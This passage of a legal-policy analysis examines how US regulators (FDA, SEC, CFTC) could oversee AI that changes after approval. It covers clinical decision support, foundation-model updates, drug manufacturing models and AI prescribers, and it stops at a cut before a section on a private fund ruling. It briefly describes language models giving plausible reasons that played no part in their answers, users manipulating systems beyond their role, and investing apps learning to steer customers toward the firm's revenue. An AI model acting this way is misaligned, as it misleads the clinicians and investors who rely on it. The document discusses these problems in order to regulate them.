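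The nodule program fails the first condition because it analyses scans. Its maker might also sell a text assistant that reads a radiologist's finished report and suggests when to scan the patient again. That assistant could qualify for the exclusion if it shows the clinical guideline and the facts it relied on. A version that gives the same advice directly to patients could not qualify, because the exclusion covers only software for professionals.

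In September 2022 guidance, the FDA read the third condition narrowly, partly because the statute refers to "recommendations" in the plural. Software failed the condition if it gave one specific diagnosis or treatment, gave a risk score for a particular disease, or supported an urgent decision. Bradley Merrill Thompson, the lawyer who had opposed precertification, represented a coalition that petitioned the agency in 2023 to withdraw the guidance. The critics had a good textual argument, because the statute mentions neither urgency nor risk scores. Federal law also provides that plural words in statutes normally include the singular, and since *Loper Bright* a court would not defer to the FDA's reading.

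The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026. Among other changes, it said it would not enforce device requirements against software that offers a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. This helps developers, but the FDA did not concede that such software falls outside the statute, and a later administration could withdraw the policy without Congress. Arnold & Porter notes that the agency still considers whether the software supports or replaces professional judgment, and whether the professional can check the basis for its recommendations.

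The fourth condition is the hardest for generative AI to meet. A language model can give plausible reasons that played no part in producing its answer. On a strict reading, the software then fails the condition because the doctor cannot review the real basis for the recommendation. On a lenient reading, the doctor only needs enough information to judge the recommendation on its merits, and a correctly cited guideline provides that. The statute's stated purpose is that professionals should not rely primarily on the software, which favours the lenient reading if they have the time and knowledge to check the recommendation.

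Under either reading, a changing product can move from one legal category to another. If a supplier's new model caused the text assistant to stop providing citations, the assistant could lose the exclusion even though its maker had changed nothing. The FDA can bring some excluded software back under device law by issuing an order, after notice and an opportunity for comment, that covers a decision-support function reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. Such an order takes time, and the agency would first have to learn about software that its maker has no duty to register.

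### The laboratory test ruling

In May 2024 the FDA published a rule treating laboratory-developed tests as devices. A laboratory designs and performs these tests itself instead of buying a finished kit. The agency had claimed this power for decades but had mostly chosen not to use it. On March 31, 2025, Judge Sean Jordan of the federal district court for the Eastern District of Texas vacated the rule in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. FDA*.

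Jordan reasoned that the statute's list of instruments, machines and similar articles refers to physical products. A laboratory-developed test, in Jordan's view, is a service in which trained professionals use such products to reach a result. Congress had also passed a separate law in 1988 to regulate laboratories, and a different agency administers it. The FDA can still regulate the instruments and reagents that laboratories buy, but it cannot regulate the service as a device.

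The agency did not appeal, according to a news item published alongside Medtech Insight's *Guidance Feedback Highlights Outstanding Questions In AI Development*. It rescinded the rule 16 months after issuing it, according to another published alongside Citeline's *A Brave New World*. As a result, no appeals court has ruled on Jordan's argument, and other judges are free to reject it.

An AI company could argue that it sells a service rather than a device, because its software is not a physical object and never leaves its servers, and customers pay for answers. But the device statute gives good grounds to reject this argument. When Congress excluded certain software functions in 2016, it must have assumed that other software could be a device. In 2022 it also defined a "cyber device" to include software that a company has validated "as a device or in a device". Also, unlike in a laboratory,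 no professional performs the service when a program answers a patient directly.

The ruling would be more useful to a hospital that trained its own nodule program and used it only on its own patients. Its radiologists would interpret the scans, and it would sell no product. A court could still hold that the program is a device no matter where it was written, especially since no federal law regulates hospital AI the way the 1988 law regulates laboratories. But if the hospital won, it could retrain the program weekly without FDA review, while a company selling an identical program would need clearance or a change control plan.

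### The FDA's risk grid

In a 30-page discussion paper published on August 18, 2026, the FDA asks 26 questions about generative AI devices. Many observers had expected draft guidance, and formal policy could be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The discussion paper is not binding, so the legal question is what the FDA could require if it later adopted the paper's ideas.

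The FDA begins with a grid for judging risk. One axis describes what the software does:

- provides information without directing anyone;
- directs the user towards an action;
- takes action under a professional's supervision;
- acts fully autonomously.

The other axis is the potential harm from relying on a wrong output, ranging from limited to severe. Advice on using hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on adjusting an insulin dose ranks high. For systems that act, Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat as less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

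A product can move along the first axis during a single conversation, from general information to instructions. The FDA would judge realistic conversations as a whole, and it doubts that adding "talk to your doctor" makes an answer less directive. It also counts too much caution as an error, as well as too little, because software that sends every worried patient to an emergency department can do harm.

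The FDA can use the grid to decide how much evidence to request for a particular device, because the statute leaves that judgment to the agency. The evidence must be necessary, and the agency must choose the least burdensome way to obtain it. But the FDA can't use the grid to decide whether software is a device or which class it belongs to, since the statute has its own tests and procedures for both. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (WSGR) notes that the FDA did not design the grid to settle either point, though it may show how the agency is thinking.

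In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asks the FDA to apply section 520(o) first and not to let the framework's grid become a "de facto new classification system". This request is legally sound. The Chamber also warns that sharp boundaries would tempt companies to design around the grid instead of reducing risk. This concern has some merit, but companies already design around the statute. Suzanne Levy Friedman of the law firm Honigman told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

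### Examining software as if it were a doctor

The FDA is considering basing its premarket review of generative AI on medical training. Reviewers usually test software on a representative sample of inputs, but a generative system may have too many possible inputs and outputs for that to be practical. Doctors take examinations, practise under supervision, and face further assessment later, without being tested on every case they might meet.

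*Benchmarking*, the software equivalent of the examination, tests the finished product outside clinical care. Innolitics lists ten elements under safety, clinical proficiency, generalizability and, for some products, the ability to act through several steps. One element tests whether a system recognizes an emergency as a conversation develops. Another tests whether users can manipulate it into exceeding its role, and refusing too many legitimate requests also counts as a failure. Testers would repeat and rephrase questions to see whether the answers stay consistent.

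The company would then confirm performance under clinical conditions. It could run the product on past patient data, use trained actors as patients, have clinicians judge real cases, or conduct a prospective study. It could also use "shadow deployment", where the software processes current cases but nobody treating the patients sees its output. When a question has no single right answer, the standard might be the consensus of a panel of clinicians or the performance of a median clinician.

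The FDA can already require most of this for a device under review. It asks for performance tests and, where necessary, clinical data. But under the statute, a 510(k) reviewer must compare the product with an earlier device, so matching a median doctor would not be enough for 510(k) clearance. The comparison with clinicians fits De Novo requests and premarket approval better, because for those the agency asks whether the evidence gives reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness.

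A common examination for the whole industry would need more formal steps than a discussion paper or guidance, neither of which could create a compulsory licence for all medical AI. The FDA could recognize an outside body's test as a voluntary standard, or use special controls to make a test compulsory for one type of device.

The Chamber objects that "competency" suggests human-like or general ability, and it prefers to test specific tasks, such as gathering information or recognizing when a patient needs urgent care. The two proposals are close in practice, because the FDA would choose elements to suit each product's intended use, and several of them match tasks on the Chamber's list. The Chamber's wording is safer in a legal dispute, though, because the agency authorizes a product for stated uses and does not certify general competence.

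### Accepting more uncertainty before sale

The FDA asks whether it could accept greater uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. A company might repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after major changes, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for drift. Innolitics, which sells regulatory and engineering services to device makers, considers this trade-off the most important idea in the paper. It argues that a study before sale covers one version and one test population, while monitoring finds failures nobody could have predicted.

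But by then those failures have reached patients. According to Lenz, the FDA said in earlier guidance that data gathered after sale could resolve remaining questions about effectiveness, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to leave those questions open until then.

The statute partly supports replacing evidence before sale with controls after it. For devices that need premarket approval, Congress has told the FDA to consider whether controls after sale can reduce the data it requires on effectiveness, but the provision does not mention safety. For 510(k) devices, the agency must consider whether such controls could speed up classification, but the product must still be substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA can therefore ask for less evidence in some cases, but it can't accept a maker's promise to monitor a product as a substitute for meeting the ordinary standard.

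The FDA must also be able to act on what monitoring finds. In *Ivy Sports Medicine v. Burwell* (2014), a federal appeals court held that the FDA could not undo its clearance of a knee implant simply by reconsidering the decision. It had to use the statute's reclassification procedure, which requires notice and comment. The FDA can still order recalls for serious dangers, but a chatbot whose accuracy falls from good to mediocre may not be dangerous enough to qualify. A company's promise to monitor its product is less useful if the FDA cannot readily withdraw permission when the results are poor.

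The FDA's TEMPO pilot already lets selected companies collect real-world data while exempt from premarket authorization requirements, MedTech Dive reports. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

### When the supplier changes the model

Under the FDA's approach, reviewers would assess the final product, not just the foundation model. This makes sense because prompts, safeguards and the user interface can greatly alter what a model does. But a supplier's update to the foundation model can make the evidence about the product out of date. The agency is considering responses that range from a note in the device maker's records to FDA authorization before the change takes effect.

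A maker could detect an unannounced update by rerunning a fixed set of cases every night, as Innolitics proposed to the FDA in 2024. Because the cases stay the same, a lasting shift in the answers points to a change in the model rather than in the patients. For the nodule product, the maker could store old findings and check each night that the report-writing model still describes them with suitable urgency. The test would miss problems with findings unlike those in the set, and patients might receive a day's worth of faulty reports before it caught other problems.

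The maker needs clearance for a significant change before it sells the changed device. If the supplier replaces the model without notice, the maker may be selling a device that needs a clearance it does not have. To comply, the maker needs control over when the model changes, usually through a fixed model version or advance notice.

Existing law lets the FDA press device makers to obtain control over changes to the AI models they get from suppliers. Since February 2026, the agency's quality rules have incorporated an international standard, ISO 13485. Where applicable, the standard requires a written agreement that the supplier will notify the buyer before making changes that affect whether its product meets the buyer's requirements. But the FDA can't make the supplier sign. A small device company may have little bargaining power with a large model developer, and if it can't get acceptable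 terms, it has to find another supplier or stop selling the feature.

The FDA could try to regulate the supplier directly by arguing that a foundation model inside a medical product is itself a device, because the definition of a device includes a "component". A supplier of a general-purpose model would reply that, like the maker of a computer chip, it never intended any medical use. The FDA's own quality rules also exempt companies that make only components. The agency could propose to remove that exemption, but applying the new rule to general-purpose models would invite a challenge under the major questions doctrine. The FDA would have a stronger case against a supplier that advertised a version of its model for diagnosis.

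The FDA proposes a voluntary alternative, the *Foundation Model Device Master File*. A supplier would send the agency confidential information about its model, and device makers could refer to the file with the supplier's permission. Brigid Bondoc, a partner at Morrison Foerster, compared this to drug regulation, in which a maker of gel capsules can show the FDA its ingredients without revealing them to the drug company. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists possible contents, including the origins of the training data, known failures, results for different patient groups, and commitments about updates.

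The FDA can only invite model suppliers to file, and it acknowledges that they have "limited incentive to disclose". It has indirect leverage because it can refuse a device maker's application if the evidence is inadequate, which gives the maker a reason to choose a supplier that has filed. That leverage is strongest before authorization. A supplier that later broke a commitment to announce updates would not obviously violate device law, and the FDA's remedies would still fall mainly on the device maker. Filing also would not authorize the model for any medical use.

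### Agents that do more than one job

An agentic system plans and carries out several steps, often using other software. The FDA says some of these systems in health care are probably not devices, such as those that coordinate appointments or draft clinical notes. Others may be devices, such as a system that controls another medical device or takes a clinically significant action. For these, the agency suggests testing whether the system plans safely, recognizes errors in the tools it uses, and stops for human approval before an irreversible step.

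The FDA can require such tests for the device function. Under section 520(o), it may not regulate the excluded functions of a mixed product, but it may assess how they affect the device function. For example, if an agent booked visits, wrote notes and adjusted insulin doses, the FDA could not review the booking feature as a device, but it could assess whether a booking error might delay a dose change.

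This division assumes that someone can list and separate the functions. An agent that chooses its tools as it works might combine them in a way its maker never described. The FDA could require the maker to restrict the device function to listed tools, which would make the product easier to review but remove some of the flexibility that makes agents useful.

### Practising medicine without a licence

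Comparing generative AI to doctors raises another legal concern, because states license physicians and the FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, some panel members at an FDA advisory meeting on generative AI questioned for that reason whether the agency should be involved at all. The Congressional Research Service reports that others have suggested treating generative AI more like a health care provider than a device.

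Software can be subject to FDA review even when it does something a doctor might do, and the objection goes too far if it means otherwise. The federal statute protects a practitioner's freedom to prescribe or use a lawfully marketed device for any condition, but it contains no similar protection for the device. For example, the FDA regulates electrocardiographs that suggest a diagnosis, even though they do part of a cardiologist's work.

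However, state law may limit what an authorized product can do. Federal law requires a prescription from a practitioner licensed to administer the drug, so clearing an autonomous prescribing system would not by itself make its prescriptions valid. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would let AI qualify as a prescriber if the state authorized it and the FDA had approved or cleared it. The American Medical Association opposes treating AI as a doctor, as the title of its *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI* suggests. If the FDA adopts the medical-training model, it will have to make clear that passing the examination is evidence about a product and does not confer a licence.

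### What the commenters want

More than 500 people and organizations had commented, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and they offered competing advice. The commenters included patients, health care providers and medical technology companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want developers to answer for the devices' safety and performance because, the groups argue, developers are best equipped to evaluate them. The law supports this position, since the FDA has far more power over manufacturers than over the hospitals that use their products. The strongest objection is that a manufacturer may not know when a hospital starts treating different patients or connects the software to new records. A workable rule would probably make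 the developer responsible for testing and give it a right to the data it needs. Current device law does little to secure that data from hospitals.

The AMA asked for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports innovation, which leaves open whether the FDA needs new powers. Industry and doctors disagreed on that question in an earlier round of comments. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, reports that the device lobby AdvaMed considered the FDA's existing tools sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its pathways. Both could be right about different products, because the existing tools suit a program that drafts radiology reports using a fixed model much better than one whose supplier can change the model without notice.

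Some patient advocates want oversight that no reading of the current statute allows. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive he would like greater oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not companies market them for health. The device definition depends on intended use, so only Congress, not the FDA, could extend it to every chatbot that people happen to consult when they are ill.

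## How does drug law treat AI that changes?

An ordinary tablet contains no software, so a company can retrain its AI models without altering the drug that the FDA approved. Drug law applies to a model only through how the company uses it. The company may use AI to control its factory, to produce evidence for the FDA, or to tell patients how to take the medicine, and the agency has long-standing powers over all three uses. Drug law applies less clearly to software that writes prescriptions, because federal law mostly lets the states decide who may prescribe.

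### Changes in the factory

In 1997, Congress added section 506A, titled *Manufacturing changes* in the U.S. Code, to the drug statute. It lets a company change an approved manufacturing process if the company notifies the FDA and, before distributing any of the altered drug, validates the change's effects on the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity and potency. For a major change, the company must also wait for approval. A change is major if the FDA determines that it has "substantial potential to adversely affect" those qualities in a way that bears on safety or effectiveness.

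The FDA sorts changes to an approved new drug application (NDA) by their potential for harm in 21 CFR 314.70, *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*.

| Potential for harm | What the company files | When it may sell the altered drug | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | A supplement | After the FDA approves it | A new formulation |
| Moderate | A supplement | 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency objects | Relaxing a quality limit to match an official standard |
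| Moderate, in a category the FDA has singled out | A supplement | As soon as the FDA receives it | A change in controls that gives more assurance of quality |
| Minimal | An entry in the annual report | At once | Replacing a machine with one of the same design |

Drug makers have more freedom than device makers to change their AI. The rule on changes to cleared devices counts improvements as well as harms, while the drug rule counts only potential harm. Retraining that clearly tightened control of the process might take effect as soon as the FDA received the supplement.

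Congress also let the FDA determine "by regulation or guidance" which further changes are major. Guidance is not normally binding, but the FDA declares that a short part of its *Comparability Protocols for Postapproval Changes to the Chemistry, Manufacturing, and Controls Information* (2022) is binding under section 506A. After *Loper Bright*, an express grant of this kind is about the strongest legal basis an agency can have.

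### A tablet press that retrains itself

Suppose a model controls a tablet press. It uses sensor data on the powder and the finished tablets to adjust how much powder enters each mould and how hard the press squeezes, and it retrains itself every month on the latest batches.

The company must notify the FDA of each change to a condition established in its application, "beyond the variations already provided for". Whether it must report a retraining therefore depends largely on what it wrote in the application. If it listed only a range of permitted pressures and the tests that the tablets must pass, the model can adjust the pressure within that range, much as an experienced operator would, and a retraining might not need to be reported. If it listed the model itself as part of the process, every retraining is a change to an established condition.

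The FDA has not settled which approach it expects. Its discussion paper *Artificial Intelligence in Drug Manufacturing* (2023) acknowledges that it may be hard to determine when a model is an "established condition", meaning a feature of the process that the company must report changes to, and that companies may need to know how inspectors will examine a model that updates continuously.

If a model retrains monthly and each retraining counts as a moderate change, the company has to file twelve supplements a year. It can make tablets with the new version immediately but has to hold them for 30 days, by which time the model has retrained again. If each retraining counts as a major change, monthly updates are impractical.

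A comparability protocol avoids most of this. It is the drug equivalent of the predetermined change control plan for devices, and the FDA has provided for it in 314.70 since 2004, about 18 years before Congress wrote the device version into law. The company describes a type of change, the tests it will run and the results it must achieve. Once the FDA approves the protocol, the company can usually report the change in a lower reporting category, because following the protocol makes harm less likely. The FDA could create this arrangement by regulation because the statute sorts changes by risk and largely lets the agency decide which category a change belongs in.

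For the tablet press, the company would have to state in the protocol what retraining may change and what stays fixed. The FDA considers a plan merely "to modify the manufacturing process" too vague, and would presumably think the same of a plan to let the model keep improving. It also considers routine quality tests generally inadequate for judging a change, because companies design them to check ordinary production.

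A protocol that limits only the variation in tablet weight could allow a retrained model that makes more tablets outside the weight limits. Suppose the tablets should weigh 200 milligrams, with limits of 190 and 210, and their weights follow a bell curve. Under the old version of the model, the average is 200 and the standard deviation is 3, so about 9 tablets in 10,000 fall outside the limits. The retrained version reduces the standard deviation to 2.5 but raises the average to 204, so about 82 in 10,000 are too heavy.

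A company can use one protocol repeatedly, but the FDA wants the protocol designed so that accumulated changes cause no "unintentional drift in product quality over time". The company must notify the agency each time it uses the protocol, and the notice should include the data. The plant's quality control unit must also approve every manufacturing change. If retraining counts as such a change, a model can retrain itself but can't put the new version into production without the unit's approval. The FDA could relax that approval requirement because it is the agency's own rule, but it could not waive the statutory duty to validate a change before distributing the drug.

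That duty leaves some room for a model to keep learning in use, because a factory can hold a batch in the warehouse until someone has tested samples from it. A hospital can't hold back a month of diagnoses in the same way. Batch testing is a weaker safeguard for biological products, such as proteins made in living cells, because tests may not reveal every difference that matters. The FDA singled out those products when it raised the problem of showing that a drug is still comparable after a model has changed the manufacturing conditions.

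Supplier changes can happen in a factory too. The FDA lets manufacturers use outside firms under appropriate oversight, but the manufacturer remains responsible for the tablets. The agency noted in the paper that existing agreements with cloud companies may not cover the risks of AI that monitors or controls production.

One objection is that the FDA would go too far if it treated every adjustment by a model as a change to the process, since it doesn't ask for a supplement when an operator gets better at the job. Another is that a company could define its approved conditions so loosely that the agency would learn about a badly retrained model only from an inspection or a recall. Both objections concern how the FDA should use its power under section 506A, and no company appears to have disputed in court that the power covers AI. *AI in drug manufacturing* (Craven, 2023) reports that commenters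 on the 2023 paper asked for harmonization and further guidance. *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA's drug centre has since added guidance on software assurance for AI in manufacturing to its nonbinding agenda.

### Evidence produced with AI

A company seeking approval has to show that its drug is safe and effective. The FDA can refuse to rely on results it doesn't believe, so it needs no special power over a model that helped produce the evidence.

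The agency set out what would persuade it in draft guidance, the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). It proposes seven steps for establishing a model's credibility:

1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the model's "context of use", meaning its exact role and what other evidence the company will use.
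3. Assess the risk that the model leads to a harmful decision.
4. Plan how to establish that its output is credible.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that use.

The risk in the third step depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model's output alone determines which trial participants may go home after a dose. The risk is high because both factors are high. In the other example, a model checks every vial of an injectable drug for the correct volume. An error would also be serious, but the factory measures a sample from each batch by other means, so the FDA rates the risk as medium. If a model proves inadequate, the company can collect more evidence, test more rigorously,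 add safeguards, change its modelling approach, or revise or abandon the use.

Most evidence of this kind comes from a locked model. Retraining the model after the trial ends doesn't alter the trial's results, but retraining it halfway through could, because "low risk" would then mean one thing for the early participants and another for the later ones. The FDA's rules on clinical trials already require a company to submit an amendment before making a protocol change that significantly affects participants' safety. Replacing the model that determines who goes home would very probably be such a change.

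The FDA recommends "life cycle maintenance" for models that stay in use as long as the drug is on sale. The company monitors the model's performance, decides in advance what will trigger a new test, and repeats parts of the credibility assessment after significant changes. It keeps the detailed plan at the factory and puts a summary in its application. The agency says in a footnote that companies would generally use section 506A and 314.70, which are binding law, to report model changes that affect performance. Companies could also agree with the agency in advance on which changes need no prior submission.

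Companies also use AI to sort reports of side effects. The duty to report serious side effects applies "regardless of the technology utilized", so a company breaks the law if its retrained model starts missing them, whether or not anyone approved the model.

The draft recommends that companies provide a lot of detail about high-risk models, including their architecture, training data and performance on independent tests. A company might consider this excessive, but it would struggle to challenge mere recommendations in court. Others may think the scope is too narrow, since it leaves out AI used to discover drugs or to draft applications. Leaving out drug discovery seems right, because a molecule has to pass the same trials whether a person or an AI proposed it. No one seems to have challenged the agency's authority here in court either.

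The guidance has been slow to settle. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* page still described it as a draft in June 2026, and turnover among the agency's leaders has made the pace of its AI plans uncertain, according to Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*

### Software as labelling

Drug companies also give patients software, such as dose reminders, symptom trackers and apps that work with asthma inhalers. *Prescription Drug Use-Related Software*, by the law firm King & Spalding, describes such products as having long been in "a kind of regulatory limbo", because they might or might not be devices and the drug's labelling might or might not mention them.

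The FDA has relied on its power over labelling. It proposed a framework in 2018 and published draft guidance, *Regulatory Considerations for Prescription Drug Use-Related Software*, in 2023. It has since finalized the guidance, according to RAPS's *FDA finalizes guidance on prescription drug apps* (online by October 2026). The draft covered what software shows its user when a drug company, or someone acting for it, distributes the software (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Publishes Draft Guidance Outlining Its Regulatory Approach*, 2023). Some of that output counts as promotional labelling. The company must keep each such screen or text message accurate, balanced and not misleading, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance for Regulatory Considerations for Prescription Drug Use-Related Software*.

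This power reaches later versions of the software only through the messages they show the patient. For example, an inhaler app might advise calling a doctor after eight puffs in a day, and an update might raise the number to twelve. If the approved labelling contains the number eight, the company generally needs FDA approval to change it. If the labelling gives no number, the new advice must still be accurate and consistent with the rest of the label. An update that rewrites the code but leaves every message the same does not change the labelling.

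This arrangement is hard to apply to a chatbot. Companies must send the FDA their promotional labelling when they first use it. They can easily send forty fixed messages, but they can't send answers that a model has yet to write. The agency could still act against a misleading answer, but only after somebody had received it.

The FDA has arguably stretched the word "labelling". The statute defines it as "written, printed, or graphic matter" on a drug or its container, or accompanying the drug. An app on a phone accompanies an inhaler only in a loose sense. But in *Kordel v. United States* (1948), the Supreme Court held that leaflets shipped separately from a drug could still accompany it, because they explained its use. Text in an app fits that reasoning well. Spoken advice is harder to describe as "written, printed, or graphic matter". An FDA regulation lists sound recordings as labelling,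 but a court would no longer defer to the agency's interpretation.

The more practical complaint is that labelling law covers only the drug company and those acting for it. If an independent chatbot gives a patient the same wrong advice about the same inhaler, its answer isn't the drug's labelling. The FDA would instead have to show that the chatbot was a device, which is difficult because it depends on intended use.

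### Who counts as a prescriber?

Under section 503(b) of the statute, a pharmacist may dispense a prescription drug only on the prescription of a "practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug". Dispensing it otherwise makes the drug misbranded. The pharmacist may refill a prescription if the prescriber authorized refills, but once those run out the patient needs a new one.

Utah began to test how far this phrase reaches in January 2026, when it announced a pilot with Doctronic, whose software renews certain prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. State law lets Utah's AI office suspend some state rules for companies in these pilots. Under the announced terms, doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and the software could then renew prescriptions without a doctor deciding each case.

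Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. Its best argument is that the federal statute leaves licensing to the states. Congress did not have to amend section 503(b) when states allowed nurse practitioners to prescribe, so a state could arguably license a program too. The counterargument is that a "practitioner" is a person who practises a profession, and that suspending a licensing rule is different from granting a licence. A company could avoid the dispute by having a licensed doctor take responsibility for each prescription, though this would be a weak answer if the doctor never looked at the cases.

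The Healthy Technology Act, the 2025 bill on AI prescribers, would amend section 503(b) to settle whether software can be a licensed practitioner. Its stated purpose is to "clarify" that AI can qualify, so supporters can claim that the existing wording already allows it. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

Section 503(b) does not address updates. A doctor's licence remains valid as the doctor learns, but the state has examined that doctor and can discipline them. A review of the first 250 renewals tests whichever software version is running at the time, and a retrained version might handle the next patient's kidney disease differently. The bill would help somewhat, because requiring FDA authorization would bring in the device rules on significant changes. However, the FDA may not need the bill to apply those rules. Software that decides on a patient's treatment without a professional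 is outside the exclusion for clinical decision support, so the agency already has a good argument that it is a device. Until the FDA acts on that argument, a state that wants each new version checked has to write the requirement into its agreement with the company.

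## Could securities and derivatives regulators use general powers over changing algorithms?

Financial firms rarely need a regulator's permission to retrain a model, but a regulator still needs statutory authority to require them to test their models after each change or keep a record of the changes. Two agencies tried to rely on general powers. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures and other derivatives, proposed rules for automated trading in 2015. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees stockbrokers and investment advisers, proposed rules in 2023 on software that predicts or influences what investors do. Neither agency adopted its proposal.

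### What the SEC proposed

An investing app can learn to steer customers towards whatever earns the firm the most money, and can do this to many people at once. The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023) would have covered any algorithm, model or similar process that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs investment-related behaviors or outcomes", if a firm used it in dealing with investors. Examples included neural networks that predict stock returns, spreadsheets that help choose a mix of assets, and third-party language models that draft advertisements. It would not have covered a web page that only displays an account balance or a chatbot that only resets passwords.

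A firm using covered technology would have had three duties:

1. Evaluate each actual or reasonably foreseeable use, including by testing, to find any conflict of interest.
2. Determine whether the conflict puts the firm's interest ahead of investors' interests.
3. If it does, promptly eliminate the conflict or neutralize its effect.

A conflict existed whenever the technology took the firm's interest into account, however slightly. Telling customers about a harmful conflict would not have been enough.

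The firm would have had to test the technology before first using it, before any "material modification", and periodically after that, at intervals it chose. It could have released a new version without the SEC's permission, but would have had to keep records for examiners, including the date of each material modification, the test methods, and every time anyone altered, overrode or disabled the technology.

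These duties would have covered all five kinds of change, at least in part. Expanding a model to a new class of assets would have been a material modification, even if the firm had planned it, while a security patch or minor performance improvement generally would not. A firm could have kept using the old version while it tested the new one. The SEC did not count drift as a modification in itself, but it expected firms to test drift-prone models more often, even if nobody had changed them. It was also concerned about models that constantly optimize themselves, because feedback can magnify small biases. A firm that licensed its model from a supplier would have remained responsible even if it could not see the code.

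The SEC asked commenters, but left open, whether new data should count as a material modification when the algorithm stays the same, and whether several small changes should together count as one. Retraining often involves new data and a series of small changes.

### Testing an investing app

Suppose a firm's app ranks funds for customers and retrains its model every month. One input is the payment the firm receives from each fund company. The firm runs the model on 10,000 customer profiles, with and without that input. One high-fee fund ranks first for 3,100 customers with the input and 1,900 without it. The payments changed the top result for at least 1,200 customers, so the firm probably has a conflict to eliminate, which it can do by removing the input.

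A less obvious conflict of interest could remain if the model also learns to maximize the time customers spend in the app. If those customers then trade more, the firm earns more, even though the model has no data on the firm's revenue. The SEC suggested comparing versions of a model to find such proxies for revenue, but a firm must first think of a proxy to test for it.

The SEC accepted that some models are "black boxes", whose reasoning nobody can trace. A firm that could not identify all the conflicts in such a model probably could not have used it without modifying it, for example by adding features that explain its output. Commissioner Hester Peirce (2023), in *Through the Looking Glass*, asked how a firm could ever be confident that it had tested enough to find one conflicted factor among thousands. The problem is a lack of testing methods, which a clearer statute would not have fixed.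 The added explanations might also be unreliable, as with clinical decision support.

Peirce also doubted the SEC's estimate that a firm with complex technology would need 350 hours of work initially and 175 hours a year afterwards.

### The power the SEC claimed

The SEC relied on two identically worded provisions, section 211(h) of the Investment Advisers Act and section 15(l) of the Securities Exchange Act. Congress added both through section 913 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which it passed in 2010 in response to the financial crisis. They direct the SEC, "where appropriate", to write rules prohibiting or restricting "certain sales practices, conflicts of interest, and compensation schemes" it considers contrary to the public interest and the protection of investors.

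This wording gave the SEC a respectable case. It names conflicts of interest and allows the agency to prohibit them as well as require disclosure. It doesn't mention algorithms, but the SEC said it was regulating the conflict, whichever technology a firm used. Its chair, Gary Gensler, likewise argued in the *Statement on Conflicts of Interest Related to Uses of Predictive Data Analytics* that firms must not put their own interests first, regardless of the technology. The words "appropriate" and "deems" leave much to the agency's judgment, and that discretion still matters after the end of *Chevron* deference.

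Better Markets (2024), a nonprofit founded after the financial crisis to promote stronger regulation, defended the SEC's proposal in a letter answering critics. It called the proposal necessary for securities law to keep pace with technology.

Andrew Vollmer (2023), in *The Relevant Statutes Do Not Authorize the Predictive Data Analytics Proposal*, made the fullest case against it. Vollmer, a former deputy general counsel of the SEC, argued that the agency had read one subsection in isolation. Most of section 913 concerns the standard of conduct for firms that give personalized investment advice to retail customers, meaning individuals who use the advice for personal, family or household purposes. It emphasizes disclosure, especially of material conflicts of interest. The provisions the SEC relied on come later, under the heading "Other Matters", which Vollmer took to mean other matters related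 to the same subject.

He also argued that the SEC's reading would make the rest of section 913 pointless. If the agency could ban any conflict under the "Other Matters" provision, it would never need to respect the limits Congress wrote into the main one. In 2019, the SEC used section 15(l)(2) to ban only a few specified practices when it adopted Regulation Best Interest, its conduct rule for brokers' recommendations to retail customers.

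Vollmer's argument is strongest against the breadth of the proposal. A rule that treats any consideration of the firm's interest as a conflict, in everything from neural networks to spreadsheets, is hard to describe as covering only "certain" conflicts. But he accepted that the SEC could ban exceptional practices that harm investors and that disclosure cannot fix. The SEC could have argued that an app that secretly weighs its owner's revenue when recommending funds is such a practice. A rule limited to that practice would have been much easier to defend.

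The two commissioners who dissented in July 2023 concentrated on policy. Peirce objected mainly to the proposal's breadth and its rejection of disclosure, though she also asked whether the SEC had authority to regulate brokers' interactions with investors when those interactions were not recommendations. Mark Uyeda (2023), in *Statement on the Proposals re*, called the proposal "breathtakingly broad" and thought it might cover an abacus, but he did not argue that it exceeded the statute. The following month, both made sharper legal objections to the SEC's use of section 211(h) in its rules for private funds. Vollmer quotes Uyeda as calling the SEC's interpretation of that section "tortured".

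Four members of Congress also opposed the plan. They wrote that the SEC should "seek explicit authority from Congress" if it wanted to become a technology regulator (Rep. Wagner's office, *Wagner, Hill, Hagerty, Rounds Slam SEC's Predictive Data Proposal*).

### The private fund ruling

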